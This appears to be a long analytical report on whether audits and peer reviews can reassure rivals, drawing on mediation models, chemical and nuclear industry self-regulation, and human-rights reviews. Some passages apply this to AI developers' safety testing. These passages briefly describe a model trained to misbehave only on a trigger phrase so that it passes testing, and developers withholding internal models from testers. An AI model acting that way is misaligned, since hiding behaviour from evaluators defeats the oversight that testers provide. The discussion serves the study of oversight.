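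If a host gains from a rival relaxing whether or not the host is sound, then sound and unsound hosts will both assure the rival that they are sound. The assurance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the rival's belief. This reasoning assumes that the speaker knows something the listener does not, that the listener cannot check it, and that the listener understands the speaker's motives. These assumptions fit rival states fairly well, though the states' interests overlap in places. A state is easier to believe when it warns its neighbour of a reactor accident than when it denies having a weapons programme, because the warning embarrasses the state while the denial protects it.

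An intermediary does not automatically solve the problem. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) models two countries disputing something they can divide, such as territory. One country knows its own cost of war, which is either 10% or 50% of the territory's value, and the other country makes it an offer. A high-cost country that admits the truth receives a small offer. It would gain an extra 40% of the territory by pretending to have the low cost, so nobody believes either claim.

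If a mediator's only information comes from the two countries, and it would pass on the truth convincingly, the country with the high cost has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to its opponent. Fey and Ramsay proved that such a mediator cannot produce any outcome that the countries couldn't have reached alone, so a mediator needs an independent source of information to make a difference. They assumed that either side can refuse a settlement and fight, and that the mediator cannot threaten or reward anyone, which is realistic for many disputes between states. In their reanalysis of data on 688 disputes between states, mediators who only passed on information, and had no independent source of it, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

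The model concerns bargaining over war, but its logic also applies to reviews. Reviewers who rely on interviews and documents supplied by the host will struggle to tell a rival more than the host could have told it directly. They can add information through their own measurements and observations. An OSART mission includes fieldwork, so it can give a rival more new information than the paper reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

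### Which reviewers a rival should believe

A reviewer with independent knowledge still has to be believed. In Kydd's 2003 model, a mediator receives a fairly reliable sign of whether one country is willing to fight, then advises its opponent. If the opponent believes the country will fight, it makes a larger concession, which makes war less likely. A neutral mediator who only wants peace would therefore give this warning whether or not it was true, so the opponent has no reason to listen. The opponent can believe a mediator who is somewhat biased in its favour, because such a mediator would advise against an unnecessary concession.

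Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, told Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but they knew he sympathised with Britain and did not believe him. In 1999 Russian officials told Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin then went to Belgrade for talks with him. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms, which Kydd attributes to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia. The cases fit the model, but two examples cannot rule out other causes. Kydd cites a scholar who doubts that Russia was still on Milosevic's side or that the threat of invasion mattered much.

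A reviewer who mainly wants to keep relations calm is like Kydd's neutral mediator. Its praise is worth little to a rival, because it would want to reassure the rival whatever it found. The rival has better reason to believe reviewers who share its fears and would have raised the alarm if they had found problems. This holds only up to a point, because a reviewer determined to discredit the host would report faults that did not exist.

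An earlier draft of *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002) explains why one side might accept a mediator who favours its opponent. NATO wanted a mediator who leaned towards Serbia, because nobody else could convince Milosevic that NATO was serious. A host with sound practices might invite reviewers from its rival's allies for the same reason. The draft adds that even a country with something to hide may accept an unfriendly mediator if refusing would look like an admission.

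The answer changes if two states each need reassurance about the other. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, found that in a single round, neither a mediator biased towards one side nor one who cares only about cooperation can build trust between them. The mediator needs a stake in the issue, moderate views on it and no great fear of conflict. These results assume that mediators place no value on honesty for its own sake. Mediators who want to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome limited bias or indifference.

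Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic mediators are more credible because their countries' media are more likely to expose a deception. By that reasoning, reviewers who work in countries with a free press would risk more damage to their reputations by writing a dishonest report, although a hostile government might doubt that the press there is free.

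### Steps that an unsound host would avoid

A host can also try to reassure a rival by doing something that an unsound host would find too burdensome or risky. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modelled such "costly signals" between states and applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. The central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

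A host's acceptance of review terms is evidence that it is sound only if those terms would burden an unsound host more. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 units to any host. Unannounced visits would do 4 units of harm to a sound host, through disruption and lost secrets, and 15 to an unsound host, because the visitors would probably find its fault. Only the sound host would accept, so acceptance is strong evidence of soundness. A review fee of 4 units would burden both hosts equally, so both would pay it and the rival would learn nothing from the payment.

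If the rival offers only 3 units' worth of better relations in return, even the sound host will refuse the visits, and the rival will learn nothing about its soundness from the refusal. The rival also needs a rough idea of how much a sound host and an unsound one would each lose by accepting visits. This may be the hardest condition to meet between hostile states, because a sound host may fear that the visitors will pass what they see to military planners. It could then stand to lose nearly as much as a host with something to hide.

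Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. They contrast their results with the view that states must always assume the worst of one another, which would mean that no signal could reassure anyone. Laboratory participants do not risk their country's security, so the experiments are better evidence that people can understand such signals than that governments will act on them.

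## Who volunteers for review, and what they leave out

If a review burdens unsound hosts more than sound ones, the hosts that volunteer should be better than average. Researchers can check this in the American chemical industry, because its larger plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme.

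### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices for waste, worker safety, emergency planning and other matters. But each firm set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the assessments, and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

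King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry, and classed plants that emitted more as dirty relative to their peers.

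The firms in the programme were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than non-members, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They were also dirtier than other firms in the same branch. In one comparison, King and Lenox found that members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for fixed differences between firms. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report a large cut in emissions while falling behind its competitors.

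King and Lenox themselves raised an innocent explanation for these results. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, and so looked dirtier than they were.

Firms also chose whether to join. If some joined because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted help, their slow progress would be a reason for joining, not a result of it. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) looked for influences that would push a firm to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant under study, including conditions at the firm's other plants. For example, local pressure to clean up a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make it cheaper for the whole company to join, but would not directly make Dow cut pollution in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative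 to comparable plants outside the programme.

The method would give misleading results if plants passed cleaner techniques on to other plants in the same firm. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found smaller increases in air pollution relative to plant size, of 7% to 9%, and only in some versions of the analysis. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership didn't reduce pollution than that it raised pollution by a particular amount.

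The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an accident hurts the plant's owner, while routine emissions mostly hurt other people. If so, members had their own reasons to act on safety advice, as nuclear reactor operators do.

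Responsible Care also seems to have helped protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms less after the programme began. The fall in accidents may have justified some of this goodwill towards members, but their emissions record did not justify it.

### Why weak firms join

Economists call a programme's tendency to attract the wrong participants adverse selection. An insurer that charges everyone the same price, for example, appeals most to people who expect to make a claim. Membership of Responsible Care worked partly like insurance, because after a spill a firm could cite it as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. This protection was worth most to the dirtiest firms, and they could join with little effort because nobody checked their work. Once protected, members could also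 become less careful, a separate problem called moral hazard.

A careful firm might prefer to stay out. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, describes "loners" that cut pollution on their own and could harm their reputations by joining a programme full of dirtier firms. Outsiders would be wrong to take these firms' absence as a bad sign.

Suppose 60% of unsound firms join a programme but only 40% of sound ones do. Membership then has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, so an outsider who gave a firm a 50% chance of being sound would lower that to 40% on learning that it had joined. If the threat of expulsion cut the share of unsound firms joining to 10%, and 40% of sound firms still joined, the outsider would instead raise the chance to 80%.

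In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. According to Lenox, the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. The comparison supports expulsion as an explanation but can't prove it, because four programmes in different industries differ in many other ways.

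### When volunteering is a good sign

Volunteers look better in studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management launched in 1996. A plant must review its environmental practices, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems. It may declare its own compliance, but the standard's sponsors strongly encourage certification by outside auditors. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, put the initial cost of the system and its audit at $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. Auditors may also uncover breaches of the law. That risk is greater for a plant with breaches to hide, so the audit, unlike the fee, can distinguish sound hosts from unsound ones.

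*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, an evaluation of thousands of American factories, found that the standard attracted plants with better environmental records and that they improved further after adopting it. The results varied substantially with the comparison group and measure used. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 plants and concluded that certified plants complied better with government regulations than they would have without certification. But other research on who joins has found no sign that certified plants were cleaner, and suggests that suppliers use the certificate to show distant customers that they are working on improvements.

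Outside certification alone may not be enough. Responsible Care made it compulsory for members from 2005, so researchers could compare members with non-members before and after the change. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no detectable effect on emissions in records from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents in data from 1,136 plants over the same years.

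The difference may lie in what the auditors could change. Firms that expected to fail an ISO audit could choose not to apply, so the audit affected who joined. Responsible Care introduced its audits after most of its members had joined, and its original codes called for management practices but set no emissions levels. An auditor could confirm that a firm had a plan for reducing waste even if the plan was modest. The American Chemistry Council, the successor to the original trade association, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollution has fallen by 6% since 2017. Without the figure for non-members, an outsider cannot tell whether the programme helped.

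A host's record can help others interpret its decision to volunteer. The EPA reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that did this and committed to policing themselves later complied better with the law. An earlier version of the paper found strong evidence of fewer toxic releases only among plants with already clean records. For plants with a history of problems, an offer to police themselves was not a reliable sign of improvement.

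### AI developers that stayed out or came late

According to Stanciuc (2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*), Meta was the only major American developer in June 2026 that had not agreed to let the federal government review its models, and the Trump administration was pressing it to do so. Meta replied that it hoped to sign an agreement soon (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). By December it was among the companies that had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

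Meta's absence was weak evidence about its safety work, because a careful company might also object to the terms or fear leaks and delays. Its signature would be weak evidence too, since membership no longer separates careful developers from careless ones once the government presses the last company to join. The testing may still be valuable, but a rival would have to judge it by what the testers could examine. Outsiders could not easily find that out, because the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

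A developer can also take part but release its model before the testers have finished. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. By Google's account, UK AISI received the model only after that release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking safety commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google said it was honouring them. Testing after release can still find faults for a developer to fix, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe a bad result would have delayed the launch.

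Foreign testers can evaluate some Chinese models without an invitation. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models this way in 2025, and the company could not narrow the scope or withhold the results. But such tests can start only once a model is public. To examine unreleased models, American testers would need permission from the developer and probably from Beijing.

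### What hosts keep out of the review

When hosts volunteer information, it is often the less serious kind. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* cites a 2004 study by Pfaff and Sanchirico of violations that companies disclosed to the EPA between 1994 and 1999. More than 90% were failures of reporting or record-keeping, and the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. A company that discloses paperwork errors may be candid, but its neighbours learn little about its emissions.

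The host of a review can make a similar choice when it agrees the scope. Military sites are the most obvious exclusion. Even the 1972 model safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a submarine. A report on civilian work cannot settle a rival's fears about the host's military work, but reviewers who know of a closed site can at least say that they did not enter it.

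Reviews also commonly omit design decisions, as WANO's did before Fukushima. A host may accept only part of a design review, as Belarus did when it chose among the modules of an IAEA mission to its new plant near Lithuania. Design faults are expensive to correct after construction, so hosts have a reason to exclude design from review, and reviewers have a reason to focus on problems the plant can fix. In AI, the comparable decisions include how to train a model and how much to let it do without human approval. People who test only the finished model can describe its behaviour, but they won't know whether the company rejected a safer approach.

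Pre-deployment access lets outsiders test models that a developer plans to release. The developer may already be using a more capable model for its own programming and research, perhaps with fewer safeguards than customers would get. It could then truthfully say that outsiders had tested every model it released. A rival would not know how many other models existed, so it could not ask reviewers to pick some of them at random.

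Developers also guard their training data, because it is valuable to competitors and may expose the developers to copyright claims. Without the data, testers must judge a model by its answers to the questions they think to ask. If someone had trained the model to misbehave only when given a particular phrase, it would probably pass unless the testers happened to use that phrase. A model might also do well because its training data included the test questions, and then behave worse in ordinary use. Training data sets are too large for anyone to read in full, but testers with access could at least search them for the test questions.

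## Why fellow professionals hold back criticism

A host can open every area to review and still receive a kinder report than it deserves, because the reviewers may notice a fault and play it down. Collegial capture occurs when reviewers who share the host's profession or interests, or expect to deal with it in future, soften their criticism. This can happen without a bribe or even a conscious decision. A reviewer who has spent years coping with unreliable pumps in their own workplace may sincerely regard the host's unreliable pumps as normal.

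### Reasons to go easy on a colleague

Peers take turns reviewing each other. An engineer who reviews another company's plant this year may have that company's staff reviewing their own plant next year, and a harsh report could invite a harsh one in return.

Fellow professionals also look for work in the same places. Nuclear expertise is scarce, and in Japan before the Fukushima accident people often moved between the industry and the agency that regulated it. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes two customs, *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"), in which retired officials took jobs in private companies, and a corresponding "ascent", in which company experts moved into government posts. The agency had too few technical experts of its own, so it relied on retired and serving industry engineers to help write its rules. These people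 were regulators and advisers, not invited reviewers, but a reviewer who hopes for a job with the host has the same reason to be tactful. Japan's government limited such moves after the accident.

Reviewers also need the host's goodwill. A plant manager who feels humiliated may delay the next invitation or tell staff to say less. Wahlström and colleagues considered trust perhaps the most important challenge for WANO's reviews, since staff will not discuss possible problems openly without it. A reviewer may therefore hold back criticism to keep the plant's cooperation, which is a respectable reason but weakens the report as much as a bad one would.

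Finally, a scandal at one company can hurt the others. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that after each of a series of accidents in the chemical industry, the share prices of companies with related operations fell within days. Reviewers from the same industry might therefore prefer that a damning report never reach the public. But fear of a scandal can also make them much tougher on the host.

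### The case for peers as harsh critics

Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, made the best-known argument that peers can be effective regulators. He studied INPO, which the American nuclear industry created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The title describes the industry's position, because if one reactor melts down, voters and regulators may turn against all of them, including the well-run ones. A careful company therefore can't protect its investment just by running its own plant well. It has good reason to pay for an organisation that finds the worst-run plant in the country and presses its managers to improve.

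Peers are also well equipped to apply the pressure, because they know what good work looks like and an executive can't easily dismiss them as outsiders who don't understand reactors. Rees called the result "communitarian regulation", in which companies hold one another to their community's standards. He concluded, contrary to the conventional wisdom, that INPO had played a major part in improving safety.

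A shared fate is not enough to make companies criticize one another. Chemical companies had one after Bhopal, yet their Responsible Care program relied on self-assessment. In the nuclear industry, INPO sent evaluators into the plants and graded what they found, so the careful companies could learn which ones were weak.

Rees's argument also does not predict that peers will be candid in public. A company that fears both an accident and a scandal will want its peers to criticise the weakest plant severely, but only in private. INPO gave each evaluation report only to the company that operated the plant, so even if its evaluators were strict, a rival had no way to see how strict they had been.

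### INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom

INPO's private criticism rarely becomes public, but there is a public record of its criticism of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO graded plants from 1, the best, to 5. In December 1984 its evaluators found declining performance and told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". On another visit in April 1986, evaluators found further problems with the operating staff, and Pate went to Philadelphia that month to raise a control rod error in person. In October INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

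On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had told the company's managers first, without result.

INPO became tougher after the shutdown. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that its recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that any improvement was unlikely to last because senior management's approach had not changed. In September INPO put the plant back in the lowest grade. In December it asked to see the company's interviews about the sleeping operators. The company refused at first, then let one INPO manager read them. The misconduct was more serious and widespread than the company had told INPO. Witnesses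 described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Pate put all this in a letter to the board in January 1988. Pate called the staff's behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed a corporate management that had punished people at the plant but apparently nobody at headquarters. Pate also asked the company to pass the letter to the NRC, the plant's co-owners and its insurer. Austin (1988), the company's president, sent it to the NRC, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues" but accepting that management had failed to correct the causes. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, Austin resigned on 3 February, after the letter became public.

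The NRC fined the company $1.25 million that August, a record at the time (the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). The agency let the plant restart in April 1989, after the company reported radical changes (the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

Pate's letter is strong evidence that peers can severely criticise a company's leaders. INPO had identified the underlying problem more than two years before the shutdown, and its later judgement of the recovery plan was harsher than the company wanted. The letter is weaker evidence that peer pressure works, because the company's managers heard the warnings from 1984 onwards and did too little, and the reactors stopped only when the regulator ordered it. The NRC had also pressed the company during 1986, so it is hard to separate INPO's influence from the regulator's. In a later assessment,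 the NRC attributed the company's full response, in April 1988, to "considerable prodding" from itself and other outside organisations.

The timing also fits the fear of scandal. INPO asked for its criticism to go to the NRC's leaders, the co-owners and the insurer nine months after the public learned that operators had been sleeping, when silence could no longer protect the industry's reputation. Pate's chronology first mentions sleeping operators in connection with the shutdown. Operators are unlikely to sleep in front of visiting evaluators, which may be why contractors on the night shift found out about it and INPO's teams did not.

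### Faults that reviewers missed at Davis-Besse

In 2002 the operator of Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, found a cavity in the steel head of its reactor vessel. Cooling water had seeped through cracks and evaporated, leaving boric acid that corroded the metal over several years. Course material from MIT OpenCourseWare notes that INPO had given the plant a 1, its best grade, and argues that this showed INPO's evaluations were ineffective.

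The regulator did no better. In 1997 the NRC rated the plant "superior" in three of four areas. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*, the NRC announced in April 2002 that Davis-Besse was among the country's top performers, and on the same day reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety margins. An NRC task force later found that the plant had not given safety issues proper attention, and that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to review relevant operating experience adequately.

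Reluctance to criticize fellow professionals is therefore a poor explanation for most of this failure. The NRC's inspectors had legal powers and did not face review by Davis-Besse's staff in return, yet they missed the corrosion too. Reviewers with greater independence would have helped only if they had also known where to look.

An older INPO evaluation of the same plant shows more clearly how a report can become milder before it reaches a company's leaders. In January 1993, INPO's team made five findings about Davis-Besse, including poor teamwork among operators in simulated emergencies. The executive summary mentioned only the plant's strengths. NRC (1994) explained that INPO had not thought any of the five findings important enough for the summary, and the NRC's own assessment of the plant broadly agreed with INPO's. The omission may have been a fair judgement, but a director who read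 only the summary would not have known that the evaluators had found anything wrong.

### What visitors told Japan before Fukushima

At Fukushima, the reviewers' silence about the tsunami had a different cause, since WANO's reviews at the time largely left out plant design.

In 2007 an IAEA team invited by Japan recommended that the government clarify how the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency and the Nuclear Safety Commission divided their roles. The government combined their work in a single new regulator only after the Fukushima accident. The recommendation did not address the most serious weakness, which was that the safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan had assured other governments in its 2004 report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety that the law "substantially separated" the agency's functions from those of bodies promoting nuclear energy.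 But the National Research Council cites several analysts who found that the industry had captured the agency.

Peer reviewers can't report what the host hides from them. Tokyo Electric Power, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, admitted to falsifying reports to its regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998. Reviewers who relied on the same records would have had little chance of noticing the falsification.

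These cases call for different remedies. Peach Bottom's managers ignored problems that INPO had clearly pointed out, so blunter reviewers would have changed little unless someone could impose a penalty. At Davis-Besse nobody pointed out the corrosion, so a penalty for ignoring findings would have been useless. A rival who reads a favourable report has to worry about both failures, and also about reviewers who see a fault and decide not to mention it, which is hard to measure from these cases.

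### An experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

The best evidence on deliberate softening comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Private auditors visit each plant in the study three times a year, measure its pollution and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. The work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

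Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these terms for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, chosen at random. The other plants kept the old system. Over two years, the new system worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
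- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also ran back-checks at some of the plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. They found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report, which would bring the rate down to about 6%.

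Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's work under the two systems. The same firms reported more honestly when the plant could neither hire nor fire them and someone might check their figures. Earlier psychological research had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. The Gujarat result is more encouraging because it suggests that improving auditors' terms of work can overcome much of the bias without having to find better auditors.

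About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings, so these plants faced the greatest risk from an honest audit. More reliable evidence and better practice went together here because the regulator read the reports and had the power to punish.

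The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They had reasons to think the changes depended on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency still attracts business despite the back-checks. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can pay an assigned auditor on the side. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling will be tempted to invent the numbers. Evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggested that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own.

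Nuclear peer review has only some of these protections. The IAEA's team leader picks the reviewers for an OSART mission, so no individual reviewer can win work by being lenient, but nobody back-checks their observations. Gujarat's plants were also legally required to submit audits, and the state could cut off their water and electricity if they didn't. Even so, around 30% submitted none in each year of the study. Demanding terms are even harder to impose on a host that can decline to be reviewed.

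### How governments review their friends

States that review other states have loyalties that no payment system can remove. In the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, governments review one another's human rights records and recommend changes, which the state under review may accept or decline. Terman and Voeten (2018), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 of these recommendations and graded each from 1 (praise or a minimal request) to 3 (a demand that the state change its behaviour).

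Governments were gentler with their friends. When a reviewer's UN voting record was one standard deviation closer to that of the state under review, its recommendations were 0.13 points milder on the three-point scale. Military allies' recommendations were about 0.05 points milder. These average differences are modest, but friends were also more likely to take part, and they took up some of the limited speaking time. At Tunisia's 2008 review, 64 states spoke and more than 50 of them congratulated it on its record. France, a donor and the former colonial power, avoided mentioning torture and free expression.

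The results don't support the simplest account of reciprocity, since governments that faced their own review in the same year were no more lenient than others. But every UN member is eventually reviewed, so this comparison can't rule out a general habit of restraint. One diplomat described the process as a way for states to "support" each other and "protect" each other from criticism. Even so, friendship reduces criticism but doesn't end it. Terman and Voeten counted 1,454 recommendations of the most demanding kind from military allies.

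The criticism that friends did offer was more effective. States were six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation from a government whose UN voting was one standard deviation closer to their own, and eight points more likely if the recommendation was demanding. These comparisons account for the subject and severity of the recommendation. Acceptance is only a promise, but states seem more likely to act on recommendations they have accepted. A separate count found that they had at least partly carried out 48% of accepted recommendations within two and a half years, compared with 19% of the others. Some of that gap probably reflects governments accepting what they already planned to do.

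Terman reports in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* that adversaries are more likely to shame each other on the sensitive issues that friends tend to avoid. But governments under review can attribute such criticism to malice, and Terman has since argued that countries shame one another most where it is least likely to work, according to UChicago News' *Why shaming other countries often backfires*. A host that wants advice it will act on should therefore invite friends who are willing to be blunt. Kydd's work on mediators suggests that a rival would learn more from a team that included the host's adversaries.

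## What secrecy of findings buys and what it costs

The usual defence of keeping findings secret is that reports would not be blunt otherwise. A shift supervisor is more likely to admit that operators skip a safety check when they are busy if the admission will lead to extra staff than if it will lead to a story in the local newspaper. With secrecy, the plant's managers can learn about the problem and fix it. But if only the host may read the report, a rival government cannot tell this plant from one where operators never skip the check.

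### Who may read the findings

WANO does not publish its peer review findings. Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, explained in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that operators should be able to discuss their weaknesses without publicity at home or interference from regulators.

The findings are less secret within the industry. According to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a members-only website holds the results of reviews of operating plants and some results from plants about to start up. The membership list in WANO's *2014 Year-End Highlights Report* includes the nuclear power companies of Iran and the United Arab Emirates. An engineer in Abu Dhabi might therefore be able to read about an Iranian plant that worries the Emirati government, but would presumably not be allowed to tell that government. Secrecy also has a drawback for safety. According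 to the 2025 guideline, companies building their first plant may not yet be members, and the industry has not systematically collected the lessons of reviews at new plants.

Under the IAEA's 90-day rule, an OSART report stays restricted only if the host state objects, so openness is the default. The IAEA puts the main conclusions of unrestricted reports on its website. It also keeps a database of results going back to 1991, which it shares on request with people in the nuclear industry. The IAEA's account of the process includes no figure for how many reports are public.

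A rival would want that figure, because what it can infer from a missing report depends on how often hosts restrict good ones. The table uses the earlier example of a review that the host steers. The rival knows the review took place and starts with a 0.5 probability that the host is sound.

| Reports that hosts restrict | Rival's belief if no report appears |
|---|---|
| Unfavourable reports only | 0.14 |
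| Unfavourable reports and 30% of favourable ones | 0.40 |
| Unfavourable reports and 60% of favourable ones | 0.46 |
| All reports | 0.50 |

If hosts keep only their bad reports private, a rival can infer that an unpublished report is bad, so silence harms a host as much as criticism would. Under WANO's rule, every plant's findings stay private, so a rival learns nothing from any one plant's silence.

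The IAEA also sends missions that advise states on protecting nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage. Their reports stay closed because a list of weak fences and unwatched doors would help a thief. That reason has little to do with candour, so a rival can't hold the secrecy against the host.

### The argument inside WANO

The Fukushima accident led two of WANO's leaders to question its secrecy. In April 2011 its chairman, Laurent Stricker, proposed releasing WANO from its duty of confidentiality if an operator failed to make progress on problems reviewers had flagged, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011). A plant could then have kept its findings private by acting on them, and staff would have had little to fear from admitting faults that their managers went on to fix. WANO's silence could also have given outsiders some reassurance that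 a plant was addressing its problems, if they believed WANO would otherwise disclose them.

In June 2012, Vladimir Asmolov, WANO's president and a senior executive at Russia's nuclear operator, told a Russian industry conference that WANO should publish its reviews. That August he said that IAEA and WANO missions had identified Japan's weaknesses years before the Fukushima accident and that the Japanese had not acted on them. He mentioned the regulator's place inside the industry ministry, its lack of technical competence, and Tokyo Electric Power's failure to make important safety improvements after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The trade journal Nucleonics Week reported his remarks in an article reprinted in nf2045's *Pressure and Containment* (2012).

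Outsiders can check only part of Asmolov's account. The IAEA's 2007 recommendation to Japan was milder than the account suggests, since it did not address the regulator's place in the ministry. WANO's findings are still private, so the public cannot find out how clearly its reviewers warned the company. If they warned it clearly, publishing the findings would have given people near the plant a reason to demand action.

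Stricker's successor, Jacques Regaldo, rejected Asmolov's idea in a 2013 interview with Nuclear Engineering International. "People say things differently when they know what they say is public," Regaldo said. He also wouldn't share the results of a review of WANO's own offices. The need to protect frank talk in control rooms can't explain that refusal, although WANO's employees may have wanted the same privacy as plant staff.

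WANO adopted neither proposal in the form its leaders had suggested. *WANO expands scope of activities*, an industry digest reposted by Kearney (2011), reported that the changes members approved in October 2011 included sanctions for non-compliance. But when Felgate, then WANO's managing director, listed its twelve important changes in August 2012, he included neither publication of reviews nor the loss of confidentiality as a penalty. Asmolov had sat on the commission that recommended the changes.

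In September 2014, WANO's board approved a grading system, and WANO now gives each plant it reviews a number for its overall safety relative to the rest of the world's industry. Outsiders would probably find this number more useful than anything else in the report, but WANO keeps it confidential. In 2014, WANO also created an "open distribution" category for documents that are not sensitive. In Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), WANO described "visibility" as telling the public about its mission and "transparency" as sharing information among its members. The main new outside reader was the IAEA, which agreed with WANO in September 2012 that the two could exchange information.

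### INPO's reports in court

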